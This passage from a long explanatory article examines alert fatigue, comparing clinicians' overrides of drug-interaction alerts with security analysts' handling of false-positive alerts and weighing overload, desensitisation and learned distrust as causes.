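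About 1,800 of the 2,448 overrides concerned drug interactions, and 87% of those involved warnings that a pair of drugs could lengthen the QT interval, so the study is largely about one kind of interaction. The QT interval, measured on a heart tracing, is how long the heart muscle takes to recharge after a beat, and a very long interval can lead to a fatal rhythm. Haloperidol, an antipsychotic, set off these warnings most often.

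Two pharmacists, working independently with preset criteria, judged 81.6% of the overrides appropriate. They agreed on 92% of cases (kappa 0.89), and a doctor settled any disagreement they could not resolve. Many of the alerts did not fit the patient's situation. When a doctor switched a patient from one anticoagulant to another, the software still treated the old one as active and warned about the pair. It also warned about acetaminophen (paracetamol) in patients whose recorded allergy was to a tablet that combined it with another drug, such as the opioid oxycodone. Doctors heeded nearly all alerts about drugs that are risky for older patients, but reviewers judged 18 of the 21 overrides inappropriate.

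Patients received the drug after 1,636 of the overrides. For each, one reviewer summarised the chart, leaving out whether the override had been judged appropriate. Two others then decided whether the patient had suffered an adverse drug event connected with the alert, and whether the drug had definitely or only possibly caused it. They found events after 56 overrides, four definite and 52 possible.

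The study's main result was 16.5 events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of an event were about six times as high after an inappropriate override (odds ratio 6.14). Patients with inappropriate overrides also spent 2.25 more days in intensive care.

The two rates are plain averages across the five types of alert. Poly and colleagues give the rates for each type, and averaging them reproduces both figures exactly. The 21 overrides of alerts for older patients therefore count as much as the 1,800 interaction overrides, so multiplying the average rates by the number of overrides gives too many events. It would give about 74 after the 450 or so inappropriate overrides and 55 after the 2,000 appropriate ones, a total of 129, which is more than twice the 56 that the reviewers found. For interaction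 alerts alone, the rates were 11.4 per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.0 per 100 appropriate ones.

If patients received the drug equally often after both kinds of override, the odds ratio implies that about 31 of the 56 events followed inappropriate overrides and about 25 followed appropriate ones. Appropriate overrides were much safer, but there were more than four times as many of them. Even if doctors had made only the overrides that reviewers considered appropriate, a large share of the events might still have happened.

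*Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose‑Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides* (Wong, Rehr and colleagues, 2018) found a similar pattern for dose alerts in intensive care, with 5.0 adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 1.3 per 100 appropriate ones. All five studies in Poly and colleagues' review that measured adverse drug events found more after inappropriate overrides.

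### Would heeding the alert have prevented the harm?

These studies are observational, and the intensive care study did not adjust for patients' QT intervals before treatment. Of its 50 serious events, 36 were lengthened QT intervals. The researchers counted any reading above 500 milliseconds, even if the patient had no symptoms, and they acknowledge that other studies might not. The pharmacists considered the starting QT interval, among other things, when they judged whether an override was appropriate. Patients whose interval was already long were presumably more likely to have their overrides judged inappropriate. They could also pass 500 milliseconds more often even if the drugs had no effect, because they started closer to it.

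In the study's one life-threatening event, the patient arrived at the hospital with a QT interval of 535 milliseconds, already above the limit. A doctor overrode an alert and added the antidepressant trazodone to ritonavir, an antiviral the patient took at home. The patient was also receiving the antipsychotic quetiapine for agitation. The patient had a cardiac arrest and died a few days later. Reviewers classed the event as possibly related to the override, but it isn't clear that leaving out the trazodone would have changed the outcome.

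The extra days in intensive care also have more than one possible explanation. A drug reaction can lengthen a stay, but sicker patients also stay longer, receive more drugs and have more time for something to go wrong. The adjustment for severity of illness accounts for part of this, but a single score cannot capture everything that makes one patient more fragile than another.

A severely agitated patient in intensive care usually needs some treatment, and alternatives to haloperidol have their own risks. To measure the benefit of heeding an alert, researchers would have to compare patients whose doctors overrode it with similar patients whose doctors changed the order, but the intensive care study followed only the overrides.

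The study does support a narrower conclusion, that experts with access to the chart can pick out a riskier group of overrides. The pharmacists worked from criteria set in advance, the people who looked for harm did not know the pharmacists' verdicts, and events were more common where the pharmacists had objected. Part of that extra risk may have come from the patient's condition and had little to do with the doctor's decision. Most inappropriate overrides did no detectable harm. For interaction alerts, nearly nine in ten inappropriate overrides were not followed by an event before the patient left hospital or stopped the drug. The researchers would have missed harms that take longer to appear, such as the muscle damage that can follow when other drugs raise the level of simvastatin, a cholesterol medicine.

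### Do interaction alerts help patients at all?

Answering this requires comparing patients whose doctors get the alerts with patients whose doctors do not, and few researchers have done so. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed measured any clinical outcomes.

A 2025 review by Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, found eight controlled studies of interaction alerts published from 1990 to the end of 2024. Seven were randomised trials, and the eight studies included 43,413 patients in total. The alerts changed prescribing modestly, with an odds ratio of 2.08 and a confidence interval from 1.01 to 4.27, which only just excludes no effect. For the adverse interactions that the alerts were meant to prevent, the odds ratio was 0.86, with an interval from 0.56 to 1.34. The results are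 therefore compatible with anything from a 44% fall in the odds of harm to a 34% rise.

Deaths were rare in both groups, at 0.14% with alerts and 0.07% without. The difference could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that alerts kill patients, but it also gives no sign that they save lives.

*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, another 2025 review, published in Applied Clinical Informatics, is much more favourable to alerts. Of its 69 studies, 58 (84%) found that alerts improved prescribing. The abstract reports that seven of the ten studies that measured patient outcomes found a benefit, although the main text counts eleven such studies.

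The two reviews addressed different questions. The more favourable one covers every type of prescribing alert, including reminders about laboratory results and about which medicines the hospital prefers. It also counts the studies with a positive result rather than pooling the size of their effects, so a small improvement in a weak study counts for as much as a large one in a good trial. Only 13 of the 69 studies were randomised. Most of the other 56 compared prescribing before and after a hospital introduced an alert, and only 12 of the 56 allowed for seasonal changes in prescribing. Fifty of the 56 found a benefit, compared with eight of the 13 randomised trials. One would expect this pattern if the weaker designs picked up trends that would have happened anyway, or if hospitals were less likely to publish disappointing results.

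The gap between the reviews is much smaller for interaction alerts alone. In *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, only ten studies made it possible to separate the effect of interaction alerts from that of other alerts, and five of them found better prescribing. Allergy alerts improved prescribing in all four studies, and alerts about preferred medicines did in eight of nine. Several of the benefits to patients, such as fewer falls and less kidney damage, came from dosing guidance, which recommends what to prescribe instead of only warning against a combination.

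One of the seven positive results on patient outcomes did come from interaction alerts, in a trial that tailored them to intensive care and found shorter stays there. Holbrook and colleagues call a three-hour reduction, probably from the same trial, minor and possibly irrelevant. Another trial used a nearly hard stop on warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the pair in the opening example. The stop reduced these orders but delayed treatment that four patients needed immediately, and the researchers ended the trial early.

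The favourable review concludes in one place that better prescribing benefits patients, and in another that the effect on patients is unclear. The more cautious statement fits the evidence on interaction alerts better. Most of these alerts do not matter for the patient concerned, so a doctor can change an order in response to one without preventing any harm. Serious interactions are also uncommon enough that a trial would need very many patients to detect a moderate reduction. The eight controlled studies are too few to rule out a worthwhile benefit. They also tested interaction alerts as hospitals had built them, and many of those alerts probably had the same low precision that leads doctors to override four in five.

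## How do security teams handle alerts, and how many are false?

Security analysts work through a queue of alerts, almost none of which come from a successful attack. In many of the others, the software detected what it was meant to detect, but the activity was harmless or the attack failed. The share of false alerts therefore depends heavily on whether these alerts count as false, and SOCs seldom publish data detailed enough to compare the share under different definitions.

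### From sensor to closed alert

A SOC collects records from sensors on the network and on individual computers, and from server and firewall logs. The SIEM converts these records to a common format and checks them against correlation rules, which describe combinations of events that are more suspicious together than individually. For example, one failed login is routine, but a hundred failed logins followed by a successful one may be an intruder guessing passwords. When a rule matches, the SIEM gives the alert a priority and adds it to the queue.

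SOC staff write many of their detection rules themselves. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed 21 SOC staff and found that they had more respect for rules written for their own organisation than for those built into commercial detectors. Some commercial products describe an alert in one sentence and keep the rule behind it secret. The analyst then has to open the raw network traffic to see what matched, which does not help if the traffic is encrypted.

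Most of the information a tier 1 analyst needs is missing from the alert, such as what the machine is for, who owns it and whether anyone has changed it recently. She can immediately close an alert about a Linux attack if the machine runs Windows, but other alerts take longer. One team investigated a large flow of data from a customer to another company before finding out that the customer had just bought that company. Another spent time on a surge of network test messages from a new security tool that nobody had told them about. Chuvakin (2024), in *Anton’s Alert Fatigue*, a blog post by a security specialist at Google Cloud, recalls an analyst who had to open tickets with three IT teams and needed two days to conclude that an alert was false.

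An analyst who cannot explain the activity as harmless escalates the alert. Most SOCs have a playbook that sets out the steps for each type of alert and whom to contact. In a company's own SOC, escalating may only mean turning round to ask the manager. But many organisations pay an outside provider to watch their networks, and the provider's analysts often have no authority to shut anything down, so they notify the customer, whose staff decide what to do. An engineer at one provider told Alahmadi and colleagues that analysts raised a lot with the customer because they were afraid not to. This moves some of the work of checking false alerts to the customer.

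Most alerts end when an analyst closes them. SOC staff later review closed alerts for recurring types and tune the rules by changing a threshold, excluding a machine or suppressing the alert. A manager at another provider said customers often respond to such alerts with "we sort of want to know about this but we sort of don't".

Some useless alerts are hard to suppress. One of that manager's customers sells a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes data, and attackers try to slip it into websites (SQL injection). Every sale sets off an alert, and the provider can't switch off the rule because it is needed to detect real attacks.

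Grouping repeated alerts also loses information. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois. If an outside address scans 200 of the centre's machines, the monitoring tool writes a single alert and leaves out the list of machines. Only about half of the alerts they examined included a target. By recovering many of the missing targets from the network's connection logs, the researchers raised the number of machines known to have been targeted from about 18,000 to 69,000. The SOC deletes these logs after two years.

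### Where "99% false positives" comes from

The 99% figure in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' paper is one person's estimate, not a count. A lead analyst at a British security provider said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives", and added that the team still had to look at them.

The study surveyed 20 practitioners online and then interviewed 21 people from seven SOCs. Five of the SOCs were in the UK, and five were providers that monitor other organisations' networks. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and two disagreed. Ten gave figures for their own work, which varied widely. One said that one in 100 of the alerts they investigated was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200. The researchers recruited participants through senior managers they already knew, so the small sample is not random, and they do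 not claim it is representative. The results can show what kinds of problems analysts run into, but not how common those problems are.

The interviews were partly meant to explain why Kokulu and colleagues reported in 2019 that SOC staff did not regard false positives as a significant problem, contrary to what most researchers assumed. In the survey, most respondents complained about false positives, but only six of the 20 thought current intrusion detectors were inadequate at detecting attacks, while seven disagreed and seven were neutral.

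Alahmadi and colleagues explain that people use "false positive" for two different things. A false alarm is an alert with no real security event behind it. A benign trigger is an alert that correctly matches its rule but has a legitimate explanation. For example, a rule that detects outdated versions of Java with known weaknesses will keep producing alerts at a company that has decided to continue using old software. Several interviewees said benign triggers were very common, and the researchers conclude that the 99% consisted mostly of these and did not measure how well the technology works.

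The distinction is useful, but that conclusion goes further than the evidence, which is what people at other companies said about their own alerts. Nobody examined the alerts the lead analyst was talking about. The category "benign trigger" is also lenient when applied to software. The rule that reacts to the sale of a table matched exactly the words it was written to match, so its alert could count as a correct detection, even though there was no security event and the rule is bad. By that standard, a supplier can call nearly any alert correct.

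The pharmacists at Erlangen drew a similar line between drug alerts that were wrong and those that were correct but irrelevant.

### What one SOC's records contain

Yang and colleagues counted the alerts at NCSA, which runs supercomputers for researchers around the world and has thousands of servers, more than 17,000 users and a nine-person SOC. Its network monitoring tool, Zeek, raised 115,617,526 alerts between April 2018 and July 2022. In the first part of that period, Zeek raised about 135,000 alerts a day. By December 2020 the SOC had installed a system that automatically blocks outside addresses when certain alerts appear, and from then on Zeek raised about 25,000 a day.

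The researchers classified only the 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 to July 2022. They defined a real attack as one that compromised a system or caused damage, and identified these from the SOC's incident reports. Failed attempts were alerts that the blocking system had handled, excluding those that turned out to be harmless. Two of the SOC's analysts helped them review each category of alert and write rules to identify the harmless ones, or benign triggers. The researchers labeled the remaining alerts "unknown." The last column of the table leaves out the 6.5 million alerts that the blocking system stopped without involving an analyst.

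| Class | Alerts | Share of all alerts | Share of alerts not blocked automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Failed attempts | 3,948,645 | 27.37% | 0% |
| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 48.91% | 57% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.72% | 43% |

The share of alerts that were false could be anything from under a quarter to nearly all, depending on what counts as false. If a false alert is one that does not come from a successful attack, 99.99% were false, far more than the half that Axelsson thought a security officer might tolerate. If failed attacks count as real, at least 27% of the alerts were real. If an alert is false only when the software was mistaken, the false ones must be among the unknowns, so at most 24% were false. Yang and colleagues defined false positives in this last sense but did not count them separately.

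The number of real alerts also depends heavily on one break-in, which produced 1,101 of the 1,114. At 3:42 one morning in November 2021, an attacker got into a database on one of the centre's servers through an account that had no password. This did not raise an alert. Two minutes later the attacker downloaded three files and started using the server to scan other networks, which did. By 7:11, when an analyst recognised the attack and cut the server off, there had been 1,101 alerts, 1,069 of them for attempts to log in to outside machines. Zeek raised more than 16,000 other alerts that day. Scans from the attacker's address had also reached the centre's network on five days about a month earlier, and each raised an alert that must have looked like any other scan alert.

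The other two successful attacks in the period raised 13 alerts between them. If the intruder had stayed quiet after getting in, only about one alert in 1.1 million would have come from a real attack. The share of alerts that come from real attacks is therefore a poor measure of how often a SOC faces one, since a single intruder who sets off many alerts can change it a hundredfold.

The benign triggers are a mixed group too. The largest category, 2.7 million alerts, came from outside companies that the centre had asked to test its defences. Most of these were checks for the Log4j flaw, a serious software vulnerability that became public in late 2021. Another 2.6 million were notices that Zeek had failed to log something. Without these notices, which don't report a detection, benign triggers would be about 38% of the remaining alerts. A further 1.4 million alerts were about websites with outside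 names on the centre's own machines, which can be a sign of a break-in but here came from joint projects with other institutions.

NCSA lets people connect from anywhere, so it probably attracts more scanning than a private network behind a strict firewall. The study also covers only network alerts. In a survey by the training organisation SANS, *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), 86% of respondents said that alerts from endpoints such as laptops and servers trigger a response from their team. Network alerts also miss some attacks. Of the 11 successful attacks at NCSA between 2018 and 2022, the SOC found seven through Zeek, and users or other people and tools found the other four.

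### Why the queue is too long

NCSA still had about 13,800 alerts a day after automatic blocking. At ten minutes each, reviewing them all would take nearly 290 analysts working eight-hour shifts. Nine people could not have examined them one by one, so they must have grouped and prioritized the alerts and left many unopened.

*Alert fatigue explained*, a page by the security company Vectra AI, merges two lists of the causes of overload. It attributes four groups of causes to a 2025 review by Tariq and colleagues in ACM Computing Surveys and six causes to IBM. Chuvakin's division is more practical because each cause needs a different remedy. He separates false alerts, benign alerts, alerts that are hard to triage, and good alerts that are too numerous for the team.

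False and benign alerts often come from loosely written rules. Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees said that suppliers broaden signatures to catch altered attacks, and that they write some in a hurry when a new threat appears and do not revisit them. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a paper on designing better detection rules, cites several studies suggesting that overly broad rules are a bigger concern than gaps in coverage. The number of benign alerts also depends on whether anyone keeps track of normal activity. At NCSA, researchers found scanning programs that SOC members had set up and not documented, and others that belonged to different units of the university.

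Alerts are hard to triage when the relevant information is scattered. Both practitioners (444 responses) and security leaders (69 responses) complained about this in Crowley's 2026 survey. Practitioners described too many unconnected alerts, too many separate tools and too little context. Williams (2025), in *SOC analysts face alert overload, duplicate effort, survey finds*, reports a survey by the security company Devo in which 84% of organisations said that several times a month their analysts unknowingly investigate the same incident more than once.

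The most common size for a SOC is two to ten people, and 79% of SOCs operate around the clock, according to *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025). A team of ten that covers nights and weekends will have only two or three people at work at a time. In the 2026 survey, practitioners most often named a lack of skilled staff as their top challenge, though only 14% chose it. Most SOCs (79%) now use AI tools, but only 36% have made them part of a defined workflow.

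Alert volume also varies. NCSA's alerts surged in early 2018, when a new variant of the Mirai botnet (a network of hijacked devices) was scanning the internet, and again in early 2022 because of the Log4j vulnerability. A team large enough for an average day will fall behind in such weeks. Real attacks also take analysts away from the queue. Most of NCSA's documented attacks needed two or more analysts, and the 28 investigations since 2016 with usable dates lasted 53 days on average.

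### Survey figures on ignored alerts

Security vendors publish much more dramatic numbers, some of which Chuvakin collected. One survey found that SOCs get an average of 3,832 alerts a day and ignore 62% of them. Another found that analysts cannot deal with 67% of their alerts, "with 83% reporting that alerts are false positives", though it is unclear whether the 83% is a share of analysts or of alerts. Vectra AI's page cites a report in which 46% of alerts were false positives. Chuvakin, whose employer also sells security software, concludes that the figures vary wildly and that we can learn little from them except that teams feel overwhelmed.

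These figures are mostly people's estimates. An analyst can say fairly reliably that she has too much to do, but she is unlikely to know what percentage of alerts her team ignored last month, and she can't know how many of the unopened ones were false. "Ignored" is also vague. At NCSA, software handled 45% of alerts without an analyst, and a respondent might reasonably count those as ignored or not.

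Average alert counts can mislead even when every survey answer is accurate. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports a survey of 250 security staff for Prophet Security, which sells AI software for SOCs. The median organisation gets about 100 alerts a day, but a few very large ones raise the mean to nearly 1,000. At ten minutes an alert, the mean would require about 21 analysts and the median only two. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (SANS Institute, 2026), sponsored by TandemTrace, describes a "mid-sized" organisation with 4,500 alerts a day, which would need nearly 94 analysts at the same rate. The paper also states that two-thirds of SOC teams cannot keep pace. It draws on the SANS 2025 survey and other research, but the report of that survey does not contain this figure.

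Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Extent to Which Cybersecurity Teams Are Drowning in Alerts* (2025) reports that 92% of respondents had had security incidents they could trace to missed or uninvestigated alerts. But 44% said this happened rarely and 30% sometimes, which leaves 18% of respondents who presumably said it happened more often.

The survey respondents are not a random sample of SOCs, since people with strong views about alerts are probably more likely to answer a survey about them. The sponsors also choose the questions, and they usually sell products meant to fix the problem. Devo called its report *The Evolution Toward an Alertless SOC*. Vectra AI, which surveyed 2,000 analysts in 2023, described current practice as unsustainable, yet 90% of the analysts considered their detection tools effective (Security Magazine, *90% of SOC analysts believe current threat detection tools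 are effective*, 2023). SANS also has an interest, because it sells training and its surveys stress the shortage of skilled staff. The figures may still be right, and the complaint that there are too many alerts is consistent enough to believe, but the percentages come from survey answers, not measurements of what analysts did.

### A queue compared with a pop-up box

A false alert takes up much more time in a SOC than in a hospital. A doctor sees an alert in the middle of another task and can dismiss it in seconds, whereas working through the alert queue is the analyst's whole task. If doctors at the hospital in the earlier example took five seconds to override each of its 4,995 false alerts, they would lose about seven hours in total. Analysts who spent ten minutes on each would need about 830 hours. A doctor can override an alert in five seconds and still be right, but that is too short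 for an analyst to learn anything about the machine behind an unfamiliar alert.

The share of alerts that security teams say they ignore is not comparable with the four in five drug interaction alerts that clinicians override. Hospital logs record a decision for each interruptive alert, so researchers can calculate an override rate, but a SOC may have no record that anyone decided to leave an alert unopened.

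## Why do people stop responding to alerts?

People seem to stop responding to alerts mainly because they learn that few are worth a response. Handling many alerts at once also contributes. People may also get used to an alert by seeing it often, but there is less evidence for this. These causes are hard to separate in practice because software that raises many alerts usually raises many useless ones and repeats them.

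### Three explanations and what each predicts

Overload means that people have too little time or attention for the alerts they receive. A doctor who sees six alerts in one visit gives each less thought than a doctor who sees one, even if all six are useful. Response rates should therefore fall as the number of alerts per task rises.

Desensitisation means that an alert loses its effect through repetition. Doctors notice it a little less each time, even if it has always been right, so response rates should start to fall soon after the hospital introduces it.

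Learned distrust, also known as the cry-wolf effect, means that people find out from experience how often an alert is right and respond accordingly. Their response should therefore follow the alert's precision. Even someone who gets only three alerts a week would ignore them if they were nearly always wrong.

| Explanation | What lowers the response | What should make no difference |
|---|---|---|
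| Overload | More alerts per visit or per shift | How long the alert has been in use |
| Desensitisation | More earlier showings of the same alert | Whether those earlier showings were right |
| Learned distrust | Lower precision | The number of alerts, if precision stays the same |

Ancker and colleagues contrasted overload with desensitisation, and counted useless alerts as a source of overload because telling them apart from useful ones takes effort. But a doctor can distrust alerts without being busy or tired, and her distrust may be justified.

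### The records of 112 clinicians

Ancker and colleagues tested overload and desensitisation as explanations, using records from a network of community health centres in and around New York City. The records covered 112 primary care clinicians (93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners) and 430,803 patient visits between January 2010 and June 2013. The software raised 326,203 alerts about drug interactions and allergies and 1,266,325 reminders about routine care, such as flu vaccines and cancer screening. The reminders usually appeared when the clinician opened the patient's record. The median clinician accepted 19.4% of reminders and almost no drug alerts.

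Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit (95% confidence interval 18% to 40%). This is a relative drop, so an acceptance rate of 20% would fall to 14%. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats, meaning the same clinician had already seen the same reminder for the same patient that year. About a quarter of reminders and nearly a third of drug alerts were repeats.

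The 30% fall is the main evidence for overload, but the researchers compared clinicians who averaged many reminders per visit with clinicians who averaged few. They did not compare a clinician's crowded visits with her quiet ones. The fall could also come from a limit on time. If a clinician can act on only a fixed number of reminders per visit, then at the median of 3.2, one more reminder would lower her acceptance rate by 24%, which is inside the confidence interval. She would still be paying as much attention and doing as much for each patient as before.

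Another result does not fit the overload explanation. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit were nearly twice as likely to accept reminders. Ancker and colleagues suspect that a factor they did not measure, such as patients taking many medicines, explains this. If so, unmeasured differences between patients could also have produced part of the 30%.

Overload, distrust and desensitisation can each explain the effect of repeats. The researchers used repeats as a stand-in for useless alerts because they could not review more than a million alerts by hand. Useless alerts take effort to dismiss, which fits overload, and people who see them learn to expect more, which fits distrust. A repeat also exposes people to the same message again, as desensitisation requires.

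Repeated alerts could also lower acceptance even if clinicians judged each one afresh, because a good reason for declining a reminder often still holds at the next visit. Clinicians overrode 87.9% of repeats when they had overridden the first reminder, and 51.9% when they had accepted it. For drug alerts, the rates were 99.9% and 58.4%.

Clinicians with more visits than the median accepted 21.8% of reminders and those with fewer accepted 20.6%, a gap that could easily be chance. But the researchers measured workload by the number of patients and visits in a year. The median clinician had 1,357 visits a year, or about 26 a week, so some probably worked there part-time, and a yearly total may reflect how many days they worked more than how rushed they were. The records did not cover time pressure or interruptions. The result is evidence against the idea that a large yearly workload wears people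 down, but time pressure on a particular day could still matter.

#### New reminders and old habits

To test desensitisation, the researchers looked for reminders that the network had introduced during the study and kept in use for at least six months. Only six had enough data, which came from 46 clinicians. Acceptance of a 2012 reminder to vaccinate patients over 65 against flu peaked early and then fell, probably because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere as the season went on. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly declined, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern.

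The lack of a decline is weak evidence against desensitisation. The typical clinician already received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so new ones differed only in wording. If clinicians had already become desensitised to reminders in general, they would have responded weakly to the new ones from the first day, and the graph would show no decline. Ancker and colleagues accept that this earlier exposure may have hidden the effect.

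In one study, doctors' responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. Desensitisation could explain the decline, but doctors may also have approached their most suitable patients first.

Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, so a fall in acceptance would have been hard to detect. At an acceptance rate of 0.3%, a clinician with the median 966 drug alerts a year would accept about three, and a 30% fall would reduce that to two. The estimated effect of repeats for drug alerts was similar to the one for reminders, but it was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for other factors. Most studies of alert fatigue concern medication alerts, and where clinicians override nearly all of them, override rates are a poor measure of whether fatigue is getting worse.

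Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of drug alerts, and doctors accepted 0.2%. After adjustment for differences such as how ill their patients were, nurse practitioners accepted alerts about four and a half times as often. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners accept more of the software's advice because they have less training in pharmacology. Both groups used the same software in the same network, so the properties of the alerts cannot fully explain how people respond to them.

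Earlier research had mixed results on whether people respond less when they get more alerts. In a randomised trial of public health messages that Ancker and colleagues describe, each additional message per week lowered recipients' odds of remembering the content by 41%. In a review of warfarin alerts, the only factor linked to inappropriate overrides was the number of non-critical alerts shown at the same time. But an influential review of override rates found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance*, a review of 60 studies, identified 33 factors that clearly raised or lowered acceptance, but alert frequency raised acceptance in one study and lowered it in another.

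### Laboratory experiments on false alarms

In a laboratory, researchers can control how many alarms are false and record every response. In experiments described in *Cry Wolf* (1984), Breznitz threatened people with an electric shock, gave them three successive warnings, and allowed them three minutes to act to protect themselves. He measured their fear and protective behaviour to study what he called the false alarm effect, in which a warning loses credibility when the danger does not arrive.

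Most people who protected themselves did so immediately after warning A, although they could have waited for B or C. Breznitz thought the relationship between fear and protective action might depend mainly on when people decided, so in a later experiment he used instructions to control the timing. Some doctors also decide what to do about an alert before they read it. But drug alerts don't frighten doctors the way an approaching shock frightens a volunteer, so we can't assume Breznitz's effects would be the same size in hospitals.

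*The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993) measured how people's response rate depends on alarm precision. Bliss gave 138 students a demanding manual task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. The alarms were green, yellow or red signals with sounds from aircraft cockpits (*Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, 1995). About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so they responded to roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% or so took an all-or-nothing approach. The urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task had modest effects on response rates.

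Students' response rates settled near the share of alarms that were true, almost exactly as learned distrust predicts. Overload could explain why they ignored some alarms, but not why they responded at about that rate.

Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms is a poor strategy for anyone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true, a person who responds to a random three-quarters of them makes the right choice 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), compared with 75% for someone who responds to all of them. Matching does more harm when missing a true alarm is much worse than checking a false one. Suppose a quarter of alarms are true and missing one is as bad as 20 needless checks. Responding to every alarm is then as bad as 0.75 needless checks per alarm on average, and responding to a random quarter of them is as bad as about 3.9.

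In the earlier hospital example, 90 of 5,085 alerts are real, so doctors who matched their response rate to the share of real alerts would respond to about 90. If they picked those at random, only one or two would be real. Doctors can do better than that because an alert names the drugs and they know the patient, but only if they read the alert.

In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (1995), Getty, Swets and colleagues measured how quickly people responded to warnings of varying precision while doing a tracking task. Participants earned bonuses or paid penalties based on their tracking accuracy and response speed. They responded quickly when precision was high and mostly slowly when it was low. At middling to low precision, their responses split into a fast group and a slow group. Getty and colleagues concluded that these strategies were essentially optimal given the bonuses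 and penalties. The split makes sense if precision there was close to the break-even point, where checking a warning and ignoring it cost about the same.

Most of Bliss's students matched their response rate to how often the alarms were true, which is usually worse than a consistent policy. Getty's participants came close to the best available strategy, perhaps because their payments gave them a definite best strategy to find. Doctors and analysts seldom learn the consequences of dismissing a particular alert, so they may behave more like Bliss's students. Neither experiment suggests that people must be tired to respond less.

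A small drop in precision can reduce trust. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes an experiment in which participants decided whether to salt against ice, some with advice from a decision aid. One version of the aid recommended salting 45 times, and 29 of those recommendations (64%) were false alarms. Another recommended it 56 times, with 38 false alarms (68%). Participants who received the extra false alarms trusted the warnings less and were less likely to follow the advice, though the effect was moderate. Overload may have contributed, because the second aid also gave 11 more recommendations. Two of those 11 were correct, so the second aid also caught more icy nights.

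These experiments used higher precision than many real systems have. The lowest level Bliss tested was 25%, while only 16% of the alerts reviewed at Erlangen and 7% of those in Seoul were relevant to the patient. At NCSA, about one alert in 13,000 came from a successful attack. If the matching pattern held at such low levels, people would respond to almost no alerts, which is roughly what Ancker and colleagues saw with drug alerts. But an experiment on students cannot establish that it does.

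#### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

Human factors researchers use "compliance" for acting on an alarm and "reliance" for trusting that there is no danger when no alarm sounds. People have reason to comply less after false alarms and to rely less after missed dangers. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), a University of Illinois report, examines whether false alarms are worse than misses.

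Override rates measure only compliance. A doctor who dismisses nearly every interaction alert may still assume that the software would stop a really dangerous order. In a SOC, an analyst may distrust every alert in the queue and still treat an empty queue as a sign of safety. That would have been a mistake at NCSA, where the intruder's login to the unprotected database raised no alert.

False alarms can also interfere with the work they interrupt. Ancker and colleagues cite research suggesting that a high rate of false alarms lowers people's overall performance because they divide their attention between relevant and irrelevant information. Useless alerts may therefore do harm beyond causing people to dismiss real ones.

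### What dismissing an alert feels like

Newton and colleagues interviewed junior doctors at ten hospitals and found that alerts requiring effort to interpret tired them more than alerts they dismissed at a glance. The doctors gradually stopped trying to interpret some of the difficult alerts and dismissed them immediately to save effort.

Dismissing alerts quickly may sometimes help doctors avoid fatigue, and Newton and colleagues suggest that it may protect them from burnout. That would make the time a doctor spends on an alert an unreliable measure of fatigue, especially since a long pause could mean either careful thought or trouble understanding confusing text. Some doctors found alerts useful even when they overrode them quickly, because the alerts had made them think for a moment.

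Doctors who judge an alert quickly can be wrong. One described reading an alert properly the first time and then relying on memory: "I just know that this is not relevant to me." The same doctor said that the next day you would have forgotten which drugs the alert mentioned. Some alerts also look alike, so a doctor who recognises them by layout could mistake an allergy warning for an interaction warning.

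The interviews contain support for each explanation. Several doctors struggled with alerts on busy ward rounds, or on night shifts when they covered several wards. Ancker and colleagues had no data on this pressure. Doctors complained about the number of alerts only when the alerts were repetitive or irrelevant, or when several appeared together. One reported up to ten in a single encounter.

Others described becoming desensitised as the anxiety that alerts had first caused them faded. One doctor said that changing an alert's colour would not help for long, because people would stop paying attention to any colour after seeing it 20 times in a day. But those alerts may also have been useless, in which case distrust would explain the same behaviour.

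Doctors spoke more directly about distrust. One compared constant repetition to the boy who cried wolf, and some had become suspicious of alerts in general after seeing many irrelevant ones. Another described distrust without tiredness, saying that the hospital's alerts were so ineffective that doctors did not rely on them, "so there's no fatigue involved there".

Some causes that doctors named fit none of the three explanations. They said alerts sent to a whole team tended to get a low priority because responding was everyone's job. One was grateful for alerts about medicines for patients going home, because the prescribing doctor is legally responsible for mistakes. Junior doctors clicked through alerts when a senior colleague had told them to order the drug, since the decision was not theirs. New doctors learned from watching colleagues skip alerts with visible annoyance, so some may have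 started dismissing alerts before they had seen enough to become overloaded, desensitised or distrustful.

Newton and colleagues did not compare the interviews with logs of what the doctors did. Doctors can describe their habits and feelings, but they cannot reliably report alerts they never noticed. The interviews therefore identify plausible causes without showing which matter most.

### Why the remedy depends on the cause

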